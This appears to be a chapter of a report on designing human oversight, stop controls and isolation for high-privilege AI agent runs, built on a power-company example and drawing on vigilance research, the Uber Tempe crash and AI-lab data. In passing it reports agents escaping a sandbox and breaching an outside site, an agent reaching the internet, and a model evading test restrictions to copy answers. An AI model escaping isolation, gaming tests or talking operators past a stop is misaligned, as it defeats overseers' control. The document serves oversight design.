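The last entry in the middle column matters most, because it lets the operator pause first and work out the explanation afterwards.

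### What the stop control stops

Stop controls differ in what they stop, so the operator should know what each one does. UK AISI's *Control Channel* documents the controls for Inspect, the institute's software for testing AI models. Inspect's pause command prevents new work from starting, but test items already under way continue unless the user adds an option to hold them too. A drain command is designed to let those items finish. Both commands are useful for managing a long test, but if an operator used an ordinary pause during a harmful action, the action might still finish.

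The power company could give its operator four controls.

| Control | What it does | What may continue | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Holds back tool requests and freezes the server's virtual machine | Nothing on the virtual machine | A few minutes, since the run can resume |
| End | Shuts the virtual machine down and cancels the agent's account | Nothing on the virtual machine | The unfinished work, and perhaps a half-made change |
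| Cut network | Disconnects the cable between the two machines | Programs the agent has already started on the server | The live view of the server |
| Cut power | Turns off both machines and their batteries | Nothing | The contents of working memory, which investigators may need |

Pausing should be the normal response because it is quick and the operator loses almost nothing if the pause turns out to be unnecessary. In a room with no outside connection, cutting the network does less than pausing, since a program that is already deleting files can continue without further requests from the model. The operator should use the power switch only when nothing else works.

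None of these controls should rely on the agent's cooperation. Typing "please stop" into its instructions is a request, and an agent in the middle of a long task may overlook it. OpenAI's Control Room, which it announced on 9 November 2026, avoids this problem on a much larger scale. It works in four steps:

1. When a researcher starts a job, the job receives an identification number from Control Room.
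2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a person or a monitor has stopped the job, the engine refuses the request, and the model produces nothing more for it.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because research teams write their own job code and change it often (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). There are far fewer versions of the inference software to protect. According to Diario TI, OpenAI also searches continuously for engines started without the check. If Control Room fails, the engines reject every request until it is back. This rule already applied to research with OpenAI's leading models in November, and OpenAI was about to extend it to the rest.

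Control Room cuts off the model's output, so a program an agent has already started would need to be stopped separately. The power company's pause should therefore freeze the virtual machine as well. Only OpenAI has described Control Room, and nobody outside the company has checked that description.

Some engineers want a stop that software cannot block. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued in September 2025 that most safety work assumes the hardware is secure and that somebody can pull the plug. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports that he wanted kill switches built into the hardware of AI clusters. With two machines, the power company can use the wall switch, provided that somebody has tested it.

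The run should pause automatically if the operator leaves. The company could require operators to keep their badge in a reader on the console, and the system would pause the run when someone removes it. A relief operator would read the page of limits and the last hour of the log before inserting their own badge. A badge in the reader doesn't prove that its owner is present or paying attention, and the staffing plan would need to address attention.

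### Reactors, robots and the EU AI Act

American nuclear regulations probably contain the clearest rule on presence. A licensed operator must be at a reactor's controls whenever it is operating, and a senior operator must also be in the control room unless the reactor is in cold shutdown or refuelling. Operators must pass the regulator's examinations, and plant procedures authorize them to shut the reactor down if they judge that its safety is in danger. Protocol 7 requires a similar presence but sets no qualifications for the operator, so the power company should set its own.

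A separate protection system shuts a reactor down automatically when certain measurements go out of range, so the reactor does not depend on its operators for speed. Designers of European reactors commonly assume that the plant must cope with a fault for the first 30 minutes without help from the operators. The operators handle problems that develop slowly or that the designers did not foresee. An agent run needs the same division of work between automatic protection and a human operator.

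A technician who programs an industrial robot arm from inside its safety fence usually carries a control with a hold-to-run button, which moves the arm only while the technician presses it. The control also has a three-position enabling switch, and the arm can move only while the switch is in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the arm, because a frightened person may do either. If the technician faints or walks away, the arm stops without anyone having to decide to stop it.

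Nobody could hold a button for nine hours, but the company can copy the principle that the run needs a continuing signal from the operator. It can also copy the speed limit. In this mode the international standard for robots normally restricts the arm to 250 millimetres a second. A technician who takes half a second to react lets it travel 125 millimetres before it even begins to brake:

250 × 0.5 = 125

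At full speed, the same half-second could be fatal. The company can slow its agent similarly by making the second machine wait ten seconds before carrying out a command that deletes files or changes accounts. Reads can go through without the delay, so the run loses little time.

The EU AI Act has the broadest rule of the three. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate to the system, those people must be able to:

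- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of their own tendency to trust its output too much;
- interpret that output correctly, and disregard or reverse it;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state.

The Act also requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, these rules cover what overseers must be able to see and understand and the authority they need, but they set no time limit for stopping the system. Unlike the reactor rule, Article 14 does not require somebody to be at the controls throughout, because its oversight measures depend on the system's risk, autonomy and use.

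For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, Article 14 also requires two people to confirm each match. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work. The two people have time to think because nothing happens until they answer. The power company can likewise have the second machine hold each of its few irreversible commands, such as erasing a disk, until the operator confirms it.

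Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas, including biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The Act could eventually cover the breaker agent if the agent's work makes it a safety component in the electricity supply. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, so most training runs of the kind OpenAI stopped would fall outside Article 14.

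### How far an agent gets before it stops

An operator prevents a harm only if the following holds:

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm is done

OpenAI has published figures for parts of the left-hand side. In August 2026 it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Staff then have 30 minutes to clear a critical alert, so an hour can pass before anyone gives the order to stop.

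The figure for stopping is much shorter. OpenAI stated in its post of 9 November that Control Room halts output within 35 seconds of "a decision to intervene", as quoted in Infostart's *35 másodperc alatt állíthatja le az elszabaduló AI-t az OpenAI új rendszere* (2026). According to NDTV, OpenAI's longer explanation measures the time from a slightly later point, when Control Room receives the instruction. The system briefly stores each permission to cope with the number of requests, which causes the delay, and OpenAI is trying to reduce that delay to zero.

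The next table shows how many actions an agent would take during each of these delays, assuming that the breaker agent acts every ten seconds and a faster agent every two. The last column multiplies the faster agent's count by 1,200, roughly the number of agents that used the message board in July.

| Delay | Breaker agent | One faster agent | 1,200 faster agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds, for an operator who is already watching | 1 | 5 | 6,000 |
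| 35 seconds, Control Room's maximum | 3 | 17 | 20,400 |
| 15 minutes, the limit within which September's alert came | 90 | 450 | 540,000 |
| 1 hour, the two steps of August | 360 | 1,800 | 2,160,000 |
| 2.5 hours, September's wait for a manual stop | 900 | 4,500 | 5,400,000 |

Most of these actions would be harmless, so the numbers measure the opportunity for harm. When a stop takes an hour and 35 seconds, the 35 seconds account for about 1% of the time. Eliminating them would prevent 17 actions per agent, while halving the hour would prevent 900. A company that wants to stop its runs sooner should usually start by speeding up the alert and the decision.

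The right-hand side of the inequality varies even more. In July, more than 30 hours passed between the agents' escape from their sandbox and their breach of Hugging Face. Business Today reports that when OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its improved monitoring, the monitoring raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the escape. Even after taking the full half-hour for a decision, staff would have had more than 29 hours left before the breach. This is good evidence that people can prevent a slow harm, although OpenAI built the improved monitoring when it already knew what had happened.

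In September there was no such interval. The harm OpenAI wanted to prevent was contact with the outside, and the agent had already made contact by the time of the alert. A quicker reviewer could have prevented further messages but not the first.

During OpenAI's tests, its long-running model tried to clear some stuck programs with a single command that would have ended every program it had permission to end. The command timed out before it took effect. OpenAI lists the case among the low-severity ones that its new monitoring missed, but an operator reading along would have seen the command as it ran.

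### Which harms need a person, a machine or a wall

| Possible harm in the breaker repair | Warning before the harm | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent spends the night on a task nobody set | Hours | The operator |
| It creates accounts and tries one locked system after another | Minutes | The operator, if the screen shows the whole sequence |
| It deletes files in a fast loop | Seconds | An automatic limit on deletions |
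| Somebody connects a cable to the outside | Seconds at most | A cable alarm that pauses the run by itself |
| It erases a disk with one command | None | A hold until the operator confirms |
| It sends a working password out in one message | None | Isolation |
| It makes a repair that looks right but is wrong | Perhaps none during the run | The engineer who reviews the results |

People are most useful near the top of this table, where the warning time is long and the right response depends on the purpose of the run. Further down, the warning time is shorter than a person's reaction time, so the company has to decide in advance what will trigger a stop. OpenAI has moved in this direction since September, and its system now pages the security team and stops the work automatically when it detects that a model in research has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表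 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

An automatic stop will sometimes interrupt good work. On a copied server this wastes a few minutes, so the power company can set its limits low. OpenAI made the first version of its monitoring for long runs deliberately conservative, and later adjusted it to reduce needless interruptions. A false stop on live equipment would be more serious if it left a breaker half reconfigured. There the automatic response has to bring the equipment to a safe state, which may mean finishing or reversing one step before it stops.

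Isolation has to deal with the harms the operator can't stop, such as a leaked password or a command to a breaker on the real grid. If the company can't tolerate such a harm even once, it should not rely on the operator to prevent it.

The number of agents also limits what an operator can do. 日本時事新聞 reports OpenAI's example of 10,000 agents working together on a mathematical problem. At the faster pace, they could take 170,000 actions in 35 seconds. One person cannot read that many, so a run of this size depends almost entirely on automatic stops and isolation, and the operator supervises the monitoring. A company that wants an operator to follow the actions themselves should limit its top-tier runs to one agent, or very few.

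### On site or at a distance

An ordinary remote desktop connection would let the operator supervise the run from home, but it would also link the agent to a computer that is probably on the internet. If the agent took control of the connection, it could use it to escape isolation.

The company can reduce this risk by using separate channels for what leaves the room and what enters it. The operator's view of the run can leave through the data diode that already carries the log. Only a heartbeat signal like Guillotine's has to enter, and a simple, single-purpose circuit can send it every few seconds. The run pauses if the operator switches the heartbeat off or the connection breaks. Because the log could carry secrets out, the operator should read it on a dedicated computer connected only to the recorder.

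The interval between heartbeats is a compromise. Suppose the signal comes every five seconds and the run pauses after three missing signals in a row, or about 15 seconds. The breaker agent could take one action in that time, and the faster agent seven. Nine hours contain 6,480 signals. If the connection loses 1% of them at random, a system that paused after a single loss would stop about 65 times during the night:

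6,480 × 0.01 ≈ 65

Three losses in a row are far less likely:

6,480 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.006

That is less than one unnecessary pause in 150 nights. Real connections tend to fail for minutes at a time, so the true number of pauses would be higher, but the company wants the run to pause when the connection really fails. The signal must also come from something the operator does, such as keeping a badge in a reader at home, because a signal that a computer sends on its own shows only that the computer is on.

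An operator in the room needs none of this, because they can follow the cable, hear the alarm and turn off the power without giving the agent a route to the outside. But an on-site operator can still be persuaded or pressured. The agent's reasons appear on the screen all night, and a plausible one could convince a tired engineer that an odd command is part of the repair. A manager who needs the repair by morning might call at 4 a.m. and ask the engineer to let the run continue. Either could also happen to a remote operator, but an on-site operator is alone with the only controls.

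Several arrangements make this pressure less effective:

- The agent can give reasons but cannot hold a conversation with the operator, and no reason changes the page of limits.
- The operator does not belong to the team that wants the repair.
- Nobody, including the operator's manager, can overrule a decision to stop.
- The operator may resume alone after a pause with an innocent explanation. After anything in the "End the run" column, both approvers have to agree before another run starts.

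The last arrangement is stricter than OpenAI's for its long-running model, in which the monitor pauses the session and the user decides whether to continue. Leaving that decision to the person who wants the result may be acceptable for office work, but it is a weak safeguard for a run with administrator rights over breaker software. Requiring both approvers after every pause would be too strict, because an operator who had to wake two people each time would soon stop pausing the run.

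The power company can also get much of the benefit of a remote observer without opening another channel. An auditor next door is already watching the log recorder on the far side of the diode. If the electrician installs a second power switch for the two machines in that room, the auditor can stop the run even if the operator has fallen asleep or been talked into continuing. The auditor sees only what comes out through the diode, and the switch acts only on the electricity supply, so neither gives the agent a connection. This requires one more switch and one more person awake until 6 a.m.

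## How well people keep watch, and how to staff the post

The operator at the console will spend most of the night watching an agent do what it should. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War and found that people do it badly. People miss more problems the longer they watch, and they check a machine less closely the more reliable it seems.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen searched their radar screens for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, yet they missed more and more submarines as each flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his best-known experiment, from 1948, people spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in short, equal steps. They had to respond whenever it jumped twice the usual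 distance, according to *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task*.

*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book, reports a study in which watchers' accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. Psychologists have since found this "vigilance decrement" in a wide range of watching tasks. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15 minutes.

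The reason for this is less clear. An operator can miss a harmful command by not noticing anything odd about it, or by noticing but hesitating to act. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. Suppose each command has a score for how suspicious it looks to the operator. Harmless commands average 0 and harmful ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The operator's sensitivity, written d′, is the gap between the averages in standard deviations. The operator pauses the run whenever a score exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. The scores and thresholds in this example are invented, but the percentages below are calculated from them.

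| Operator | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion | Harmful commands caught | Harmless commands paused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the watch | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Later, more reluctant to pause | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Later, less able to tell them apart | 1 | 1 | 50% | 16% |

Both later operators catch half of the harmful commands, but the reluctant one has almost stopped making needless pauses. Counting needless pauses can therefore give the company some idea of which problem it has. If they become rare while the operator is also missing harmful commands, the operator has probably become reluctant or stopped looking at the screen.

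Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the argument over these explanations back to 1963. Some early researchers thought that reluctance is the main problem when events come slowly, and that sensitivity declines more when they come fast. Recent work has questioned how much sensitivity declines at all. The breaker operator sees one full command every 100 seconds on average, which is slow compared with experiments that showed something new every few seconds. The most likely failure at 3 a.m. may therefore be an operator who notices an odd command but doesn't stop it, which is another reason to let operators pause without justifying it.

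Monitoring a top-tier run is easier than the clock test in one respect, because a command stays on the screen for the operator to reread, while a double jump is over in an instant. But harmful commands are much rarer than the laboratory signals. Klein and Feltmate reproduce three classic curves from experiments with about 30 signals an hour, while a harmful command might turn up once in a hundred nights. People are less likely to detect a signal when signals are rare, so the operator could do worse than Mackworth's participants.

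A 1978 study for the FAA, the American aviation regulator, used a task closer to working at a real console. Fifty-two people watched a simulated radar display for two hours, looking for changes in the letters and numbers on the screen. The display always showed 16 targets. There were ten changes in each half-hour, and people took longer to notice them as the session went on.

Experiments with more complicated displays gave conflicting results. In one, people who watched three displays at once got worse almost immediately. In others, people who watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours got little or no worse, although they missed signals throughout. Reading an agent's log is also complicated, so the company can't assume that its operators' performance will follow Mackworth's curve, or that they will catch everything at the start.

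### When the machine rarely fails

Mackworth's participants only had to spot a signal, but an operator who pauses a run must also work out what has happened and what to do next. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this second step in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. People did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or make decisions, and had different amounts of control over it. When the program failed, people who had lost track of the situation took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the shift from actively working on the problem to passively following the program.

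The breaker operator could have the same difficulty. Someone who has watched the agent change 40 settings may remember each change and still need several minutes to work out how a half-finished repair affects the rest of the server. The experiment used a much simpler task, so it can't show how long the operator's delay would be.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on this kind of over-reliance in 2010. They described complacency as checking an automated system too little, typically because it seldom fails. It occurred mainly when other tasks competed for people's attention, and it affected both experts and beginners. Simple practice did not eliminate it. Even an experienced operator is therefore more likely to become complacent if they answer email during the run, although an operator with no other tasks may look for something else to do.

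### The operator in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing the car's driving system and had put an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The details here come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

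The car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a crash, and relied on the operator to intervene. The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about one second before impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react in time to prevent the crash.

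The operator looked down for 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving, or almost 11 minutes. Her longest glance down lasted 26.5 seconds. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, inexperience and impairment as factors. She had completed at least three weeks of training and had supervised the car on the same route 73 times. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes when it hit the woman, so a half-hour limit on each watch would not have been enough.

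About five months earlier, Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars, which let it put more cars on the road. Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video. Even so, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. The operator in the crash was not one of them, and she had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

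Her post was very similar to the one in Protocol 7. She was present throughout, and she had the authority and the means to stop a machine that almost never needed stopping. The main difference is that a breaker operator will often have minutes to react. The company can also keep phones out of the room, as it should anyway for isolation. One crash can't show how often operators lose attention, but it shows how little a company can learn from an operator's training record and good reviews.

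After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a compulsory break after two. The NTSB concluded that the second person and the live monitoring only began to address the problem.

### People who supervise AI agents

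Much of the recent data on how people supervise AI agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By default, it used to ask users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reported an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

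Testing whether reviewers are careful requires showing them commands they should refuse. Their approval rate alone is not enough, because if 97 out of 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97. Anthropic ran such a test, and Hyrax, a website that covers coding agents, reports the results. People stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, which labels commands as safe or dangerous, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did not get worse during the session.

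If the breaker agent asked its operator to approve every request, one every ten seconds, the operator would reach the 50th in less than nine minutes:

50 × 10 = 500 seconds

Anthropic has an interest in these numbers because it built the classifier and used the comparison to justify making automated review the default. Also, the people in its test were reviewing programming commands. An engineer who knows the breakers and has no other work should do better than 13.6%, but the test doesn't show how much better.

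Anthropic's data on ordinary use are somewhat more encouraging, because they show that people who stop approving every step do not necessarily stop watching. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that new users let Claude Code work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users, where a turn is the agent's work after one instruction. The Decoder considered this a modest increase.

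But users may interrupt to correct clumsy code rather than to respond to danger, and the count does not show which dangers they missed. The sessions were also much shorter than a top-tier run. Even in the longest sessions, Claude Code worked for only a little over 45 minutes before stopping, about a twelfth of the power company's nine hours.

Some users also divide their attention, which is when complacency tends to appear. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually opens three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. He goes back to reviewing each step when the work affects other teams. This is sensible for programming, but an operator in the top tier should watch only one run.

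The incidents at OpenAI add a few real cases in which staff saw the right alert and then made a bad decision or put off deciding. None of the studies described here measured how much one person misses while watching one highly privileged agent for a whole night, so the power company will have to measure that itself.

### Breaks, active work and planted tests

Urging people to pay attention had no effect in Mackworth's experiments, so a stern briefing at 9 p.m. is unlikely to help much. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance did reduce or eliminate the decline. In another experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people who were interrupted for 30 seconds every five minutes noticed more signals and reacted faster than those who worked without interruptions.

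The breaker operator should therefore watch for half an hour, then rest for half an hour while someone else takes over. Attention may already have dropped considerably after 15 minutes, so a shorter watch might be better. But each handover takes time, and the new operator has to catch up.

Giving the operator some of the work should help too. Endsley and Kiris found that how much control people had strongly affected how well they kept track of the situation. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, researchers already understand well how intermittently returning control to the operator prevents complacency. The power company could pause the agent once an hour and have the operator make the next breaker change by hand. If each change takes ten minutes, this adds an hour and a half to a nine-hour job. A quicker alternative, which doesn't have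 the same evidence behind it, is to ask the operator to predict the agent's next change and then compare the prediction with what the agent does.

Another proposed remedy is transparency. According to a presentation on a NASA site, more automation brings greater benefits when the system works and greater problems when it fails, but showing people what the system is doing can reduce those problems. The breaker operator's live log and running comparison of settings already serve this purpose.

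The company can also plant test events, in which the second machine shows the operator a convincing but harmful command and never carries it out. Airport security software similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Good laboratory evidence supports part of this idea. More frequent signals make detection faster and more accurate, and people who train with frequent signals keep some of the benefit when the signals become rare.

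Operators who expect more signals will detect more of them but also raise more false alarms. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate review, signals made up between 2% and 36% of events, and both correct detections and false alarms rose as signals became more common. Needless pauses do little harm on a copied server, so the extra detections are worth the extra false alarms.

The operator must treat every suspicious command as real. If the command was a test, the screen can say so after the operator pauses the run, which also provides the feedback that helped in Mackworth's experiments. Displaying a score constantly may be a bad idea, because people in a more recent experiment responded more slowly when they received visual feedback linked to their performance.

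A few tests won't establish that an operator is reliable. With two an hour, the company gets 18 results in a night. Even if the operators catch all 18, a true miss rate of about 15% would still be plausible at 95% confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/18) ≈ 0.15

After ten such nights, with 180 catches and no misses, the limit falls below 2%. The tests would also need to resemble the harms that worry the company. An operator who always spots a command to erase the disk might still miss a wrong time delay.

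### Fewer decisions, and help from a monitor

Hyrax reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of individual requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. It interprets this to mean that programmers read plans carefully and approve single commands by reflex. Users may have rejected many plans because they preferred a different design, so the 39% figure is weak evidence that people notice danger in a plan, though it does suggest that they read plans before answering.

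The power company could have the agent submit a short plan for each group of breakers. With 12 groups, the operator would carefully review a plan about every 45 minutes. Approving a plan should not authorize everything the agent then does, because a plan that seems harmless can contain a harmful step. The second machine would still hold each irreversible command for confirmation, and the operator would still watch the live log.

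An automated monitor can help the operator decide where to look. In a simple version of this, Claude Code goes back to asking the user if its classifier blocks three commands in a row or 20 in a session. For the breaker repair, a monitor could highlight a command, show what led up to it and pause the run until the operator responds.

The operator may then start treating every command without a highlight as safe. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people who use automated advice miss problems it does not report and sometimes follow it when it is wrong. Both novices and experts make these errors, and training and instructions do not reliably prevent them.

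In Anthropic's test, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If people caught 13.6% of those as well, they would stop about 16 more and leave 100. If they relied entirely on the classifier, they would stop none. Even 16 is optimistic, because a command the classifier misses may also look harmless to a person.

More alerts are not necessarily better. Suppose the monitor wrongly highlights 1% of harmless commands, and one of the night's 3,240 commands is dangerous. The operator would get about 32 false alerts and at most one real one. After a few nights, the operator could start dismissing alerts as automatically as approving requests.

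The company should therefore include some test events that its monitor will not highlight. If the operator catches nearly all the highlighted tests and few of the others, the operator is watching the monitor rather than the agent. The monitor may still be worth keeping, but the company cannot count the operator as a second safeguard.

### How many people one seat needs

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one seat filled all week takes 4.2 people who each work 40 hours:

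168 / 40 = 4.2

Half-hour watches, each followed by a half-hour rest, double the number of people needed, because people spend only half of their paid time at the console. A second seat doubles it again. The last column below assumes that each person is available for 44 weeks a year, to allow for holidays, illness and training.

| Arrangement | Paid hours per week | People | People, allowing for absences |
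|---|---|---|---|
| One seat, no rest between watches | 168 | 4.2 | 5 |
| One seat, half-hour watches with equal rest | 336 | 8.4 | 10 |
| Two seats, half-hour watches with equal rest | 672 | 16.8 | 20 |

These are full-time posts for engineers who know the breakers. The company needs enough people to cover a single run from start to finish. The next table assumes that everyone gets the half-hour rests.

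| Length of run | People for one seat | People for two seats |
|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | 2 | 4 |
| 24 hours, in eight-hour shifts | 6 | 12 |
| One week | 9 | 17 |
| All year | 10 | 20 |

A company with four suitable engineers could therefore fill one seat for about 18 hours, with two pairs each working a nine-hour shift. With two seats, the same four could cover only nine hours. A job that takes a week would need nine engineers even with one seat, and many companies would struggle to spare them. Dividing the job into one-shift runs that each end at a safe stopping point is usually more practical. The company must still classify those runs together.

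The numbers also limit how many agents people can watch individually. At one seat per agent, with rests, supervising the roughly 1,200 agents from OpenAI's July incident around the clock would take about 10,000 people:

1,200 × 8.4 = 10,080

If the power company can spare only two operators for the night, they can either both watch throughout or take turns. The NTSB considered the second person in Uber's cars a useful safeguard, partly as a reminder of the first person's duties. But two people watching for nine hours will both tire, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that teams can over-rely on automation too. Taking turns is probably better here because the auditor next door is already a second observer with a second power switch.

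The auditor needs relief as well, since watching a recorder that almost never stops is another vigilance task. A buzzer that sounds when log entries stop arriving would spare the auditor the dullest part of the task. A third operator could relieve the auditor at night, provided the company keeps the person at the recorder separate from the person at the console during each watch.

With two operators, the nine-hour run has 18 watches and 17 changes of operator. Before taking over, the relief reads the last hour of the log, which contains about 36 fully displayed commands. At ten seconds each, that takes six minutes and leaves 24 minutes of rest. The run pauses while the operators swap badges, so the schedule should allow about a minute for each change.

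The company should also ask whether the run has to take place at night. People are particularly bad at watching for rare events after disrupted sleep, and no customer depends on the copy the agent is working on. If the agent ran from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., the same two operators could do the job, they would be more alert, and the approvers would be easier to reach.

### When presence becomes nominal

An operator can sit in the chair all night with a badge in the reader and contribute nothing. The easiest sign to check is the number of pauses. Suppose one in every 100 displayed commands deserves a closer look. The chance that none of the night's 324 commands does is only about 4%:

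0.99³²⁴ ≈ 0.04

A night without a single pause is a reason to ask whether the operator was paying attention, though the agent may have had an unusually easy repair. Planted tests help to settle this, because the company knows the operator should have paused the run for each one. The company should compare results from the first and last ten minutes of each watch. If, over several nights, operators miss more tests in the last ten minutes than in the first, their watches are too long.

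Very quick approvals are another warning sign. Checking the target of a command to erase a disk might take 20 seconds. An operator who confirms it in two has not checked it, and one who answers every request that quickly has probably stopped reading them. Handovers can be checked in a similar way, using the badge reader. If the relief operator always takes over without opening the last hour of the log, the handover is only a formality.

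Somebody outside the repair team should review these records, along with randomly chosen parts of the console's video. Uber had video that could show its operators using their phones, but it usually checked only after somebody reported a possible violation. A supervisor who waits for reports will mostly learn about operators whose colleagues are willing to report them.

Uber dismissed nine of the 18 operators it caught and retrained the other nine. Some misconduct may deserve that, but a company that finds several inattentive operators should first look at the length of their watches, the time of day and the number of alerts. It should also record the affected hours as unattended, even if the attendance sheet lists an operator as present. An engineer must then read the full log for those hours before anyone considers loading the repaired settings into the real grid.

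## What isolation costs in usefulness, and when to loosen it

When the run ends at 6 a.m., the repaired settings exist only on a server with no outside connection, and the real grid still has every fault it had the evening before. The power company put the run in the top tier because a mistake in breaker software can cause a power cut. Isolation keeps the agent from causing one, but it also means the agent can't apply its repairs to the grid. Somebody has to carry the results out and install them, which is slower than letting the agent do it.

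For other tasks, isolation can cost almost nothing or make the work pointless. The difference lies in what the task needs from outside.

### Four kinds of task

| What the task needs | Example | Substitute for a connection | What the team loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Searching for a mathematical proof | None needed | Some preparation time |
| Stored material | Most programming and research | Saved web pages and local copies of software packages | Recent pages, and pages nobody saved |
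| A realistic target | Testing a system's security | A working copy or a simulation of the target | The oddities of the real system and the people who defend it |
| A live effect | Repairing a system in use | People who carry the results out and apply them | Speed and direct feedback |

A proof search is the easiest kind of run to isolate. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that comes with software for checking every step. That software can run on the same machine as the agent, so it works just as well without a network connection. The team brings in the problem and a library of known results, then takes the proof out as a text file at the end.

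In a test with known answers, a connection can let the agent cheat. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around a test environment's restrictions and copied answers from the code-sharing site GitHub.

Programming and research usually need more, but most of what they need can be saved in advance. OpenAI's store of web pages shows that this is possible on a very large scale. It is less clear how much a model loses by learning from the store. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports that OpenAI acknowledges a live connection is useful for teaching models to browse and use the web, and InfoCom considers it uncertain whether saved pages and simulations will work as well.

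Small gaps in a store can affect many tasks. Suppose a research task draws on 20 web pages, and the store holds 95% of the pages an agent might want. If the gaps are random, the agent will find all 20 in only about 36% of tasks:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

With 99% of the pages, it will find all 20 in about 82% of tasks. The loss is smaller in practice, because an agent that can't open one page can often use another. Old pages may be a bigger problem than missing ones. If the manufacturer of the breakers withdrew a recommended setting last week, the saved manual will still list it, and the agent has no way to find out. The power company should date every document it imports and have an engineer check for newer notices before anyone installs the repair.

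In ExploitGym, the test behind OpenAI's July incident, agents try to turn real software flaws into working attacks. A tester can run the flawed software on an isolated machine, so no real organisation has to be attacked. But a copy usually leaves out much of what makes an organisation vulnerable, such as forgotten accounts, half-finished upgrades and staff who respond to phishing emails. An agent working on the copy might find every flaw in the software and still miss the way an attacker would get into the real organisation.

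Some customers will therefore want to test their live systems. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a model for this kind of work that finds exploitable flaws and develops fixes. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This approach relies on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Such training can make an agent less likely to attack the wrong system, but the agent is still connected to that system. If a customer can run a suitable model on its own hardware, it is safer to bring the model inside the network being tested and disconnect that whole network from the outside during the test.

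Repairing a system in use is the hardest task to isolate. At the power company, an engineer can install the agent's settings on the real grid by hand. If each of the 12 groups of breakers takes half an hour, the job takes six hours, while a connected agent could send all the settings in minutes. But installing them by hand lets the engineer stop after the first group if something looks wrong, before the mistake reaches the other 11.

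The loss of feedback is more serious. Some faults appear only when a breaker carries real current, so the agent could finish a repair that works on the copy but fails on the grid. An engineer would then have to record what happened, bring the measurements in on a new drive and start another isolated run, so each attempt at the repair would take a night.

Some live work is too fast for people to relay, such as the adjustments every few seconds that keep a grid's supply and demand in balance. The company could use the agent to write an ordinary control program in isolation, then install the program once engineers have read and tested it. A program of a few hundred lines has a limited range of behaviour that engineers can examine beforehand. The company loses the agent's ability to handle unforeseen events, but it may not want an agent improvising on a live grid.

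### What OpenAI has paid

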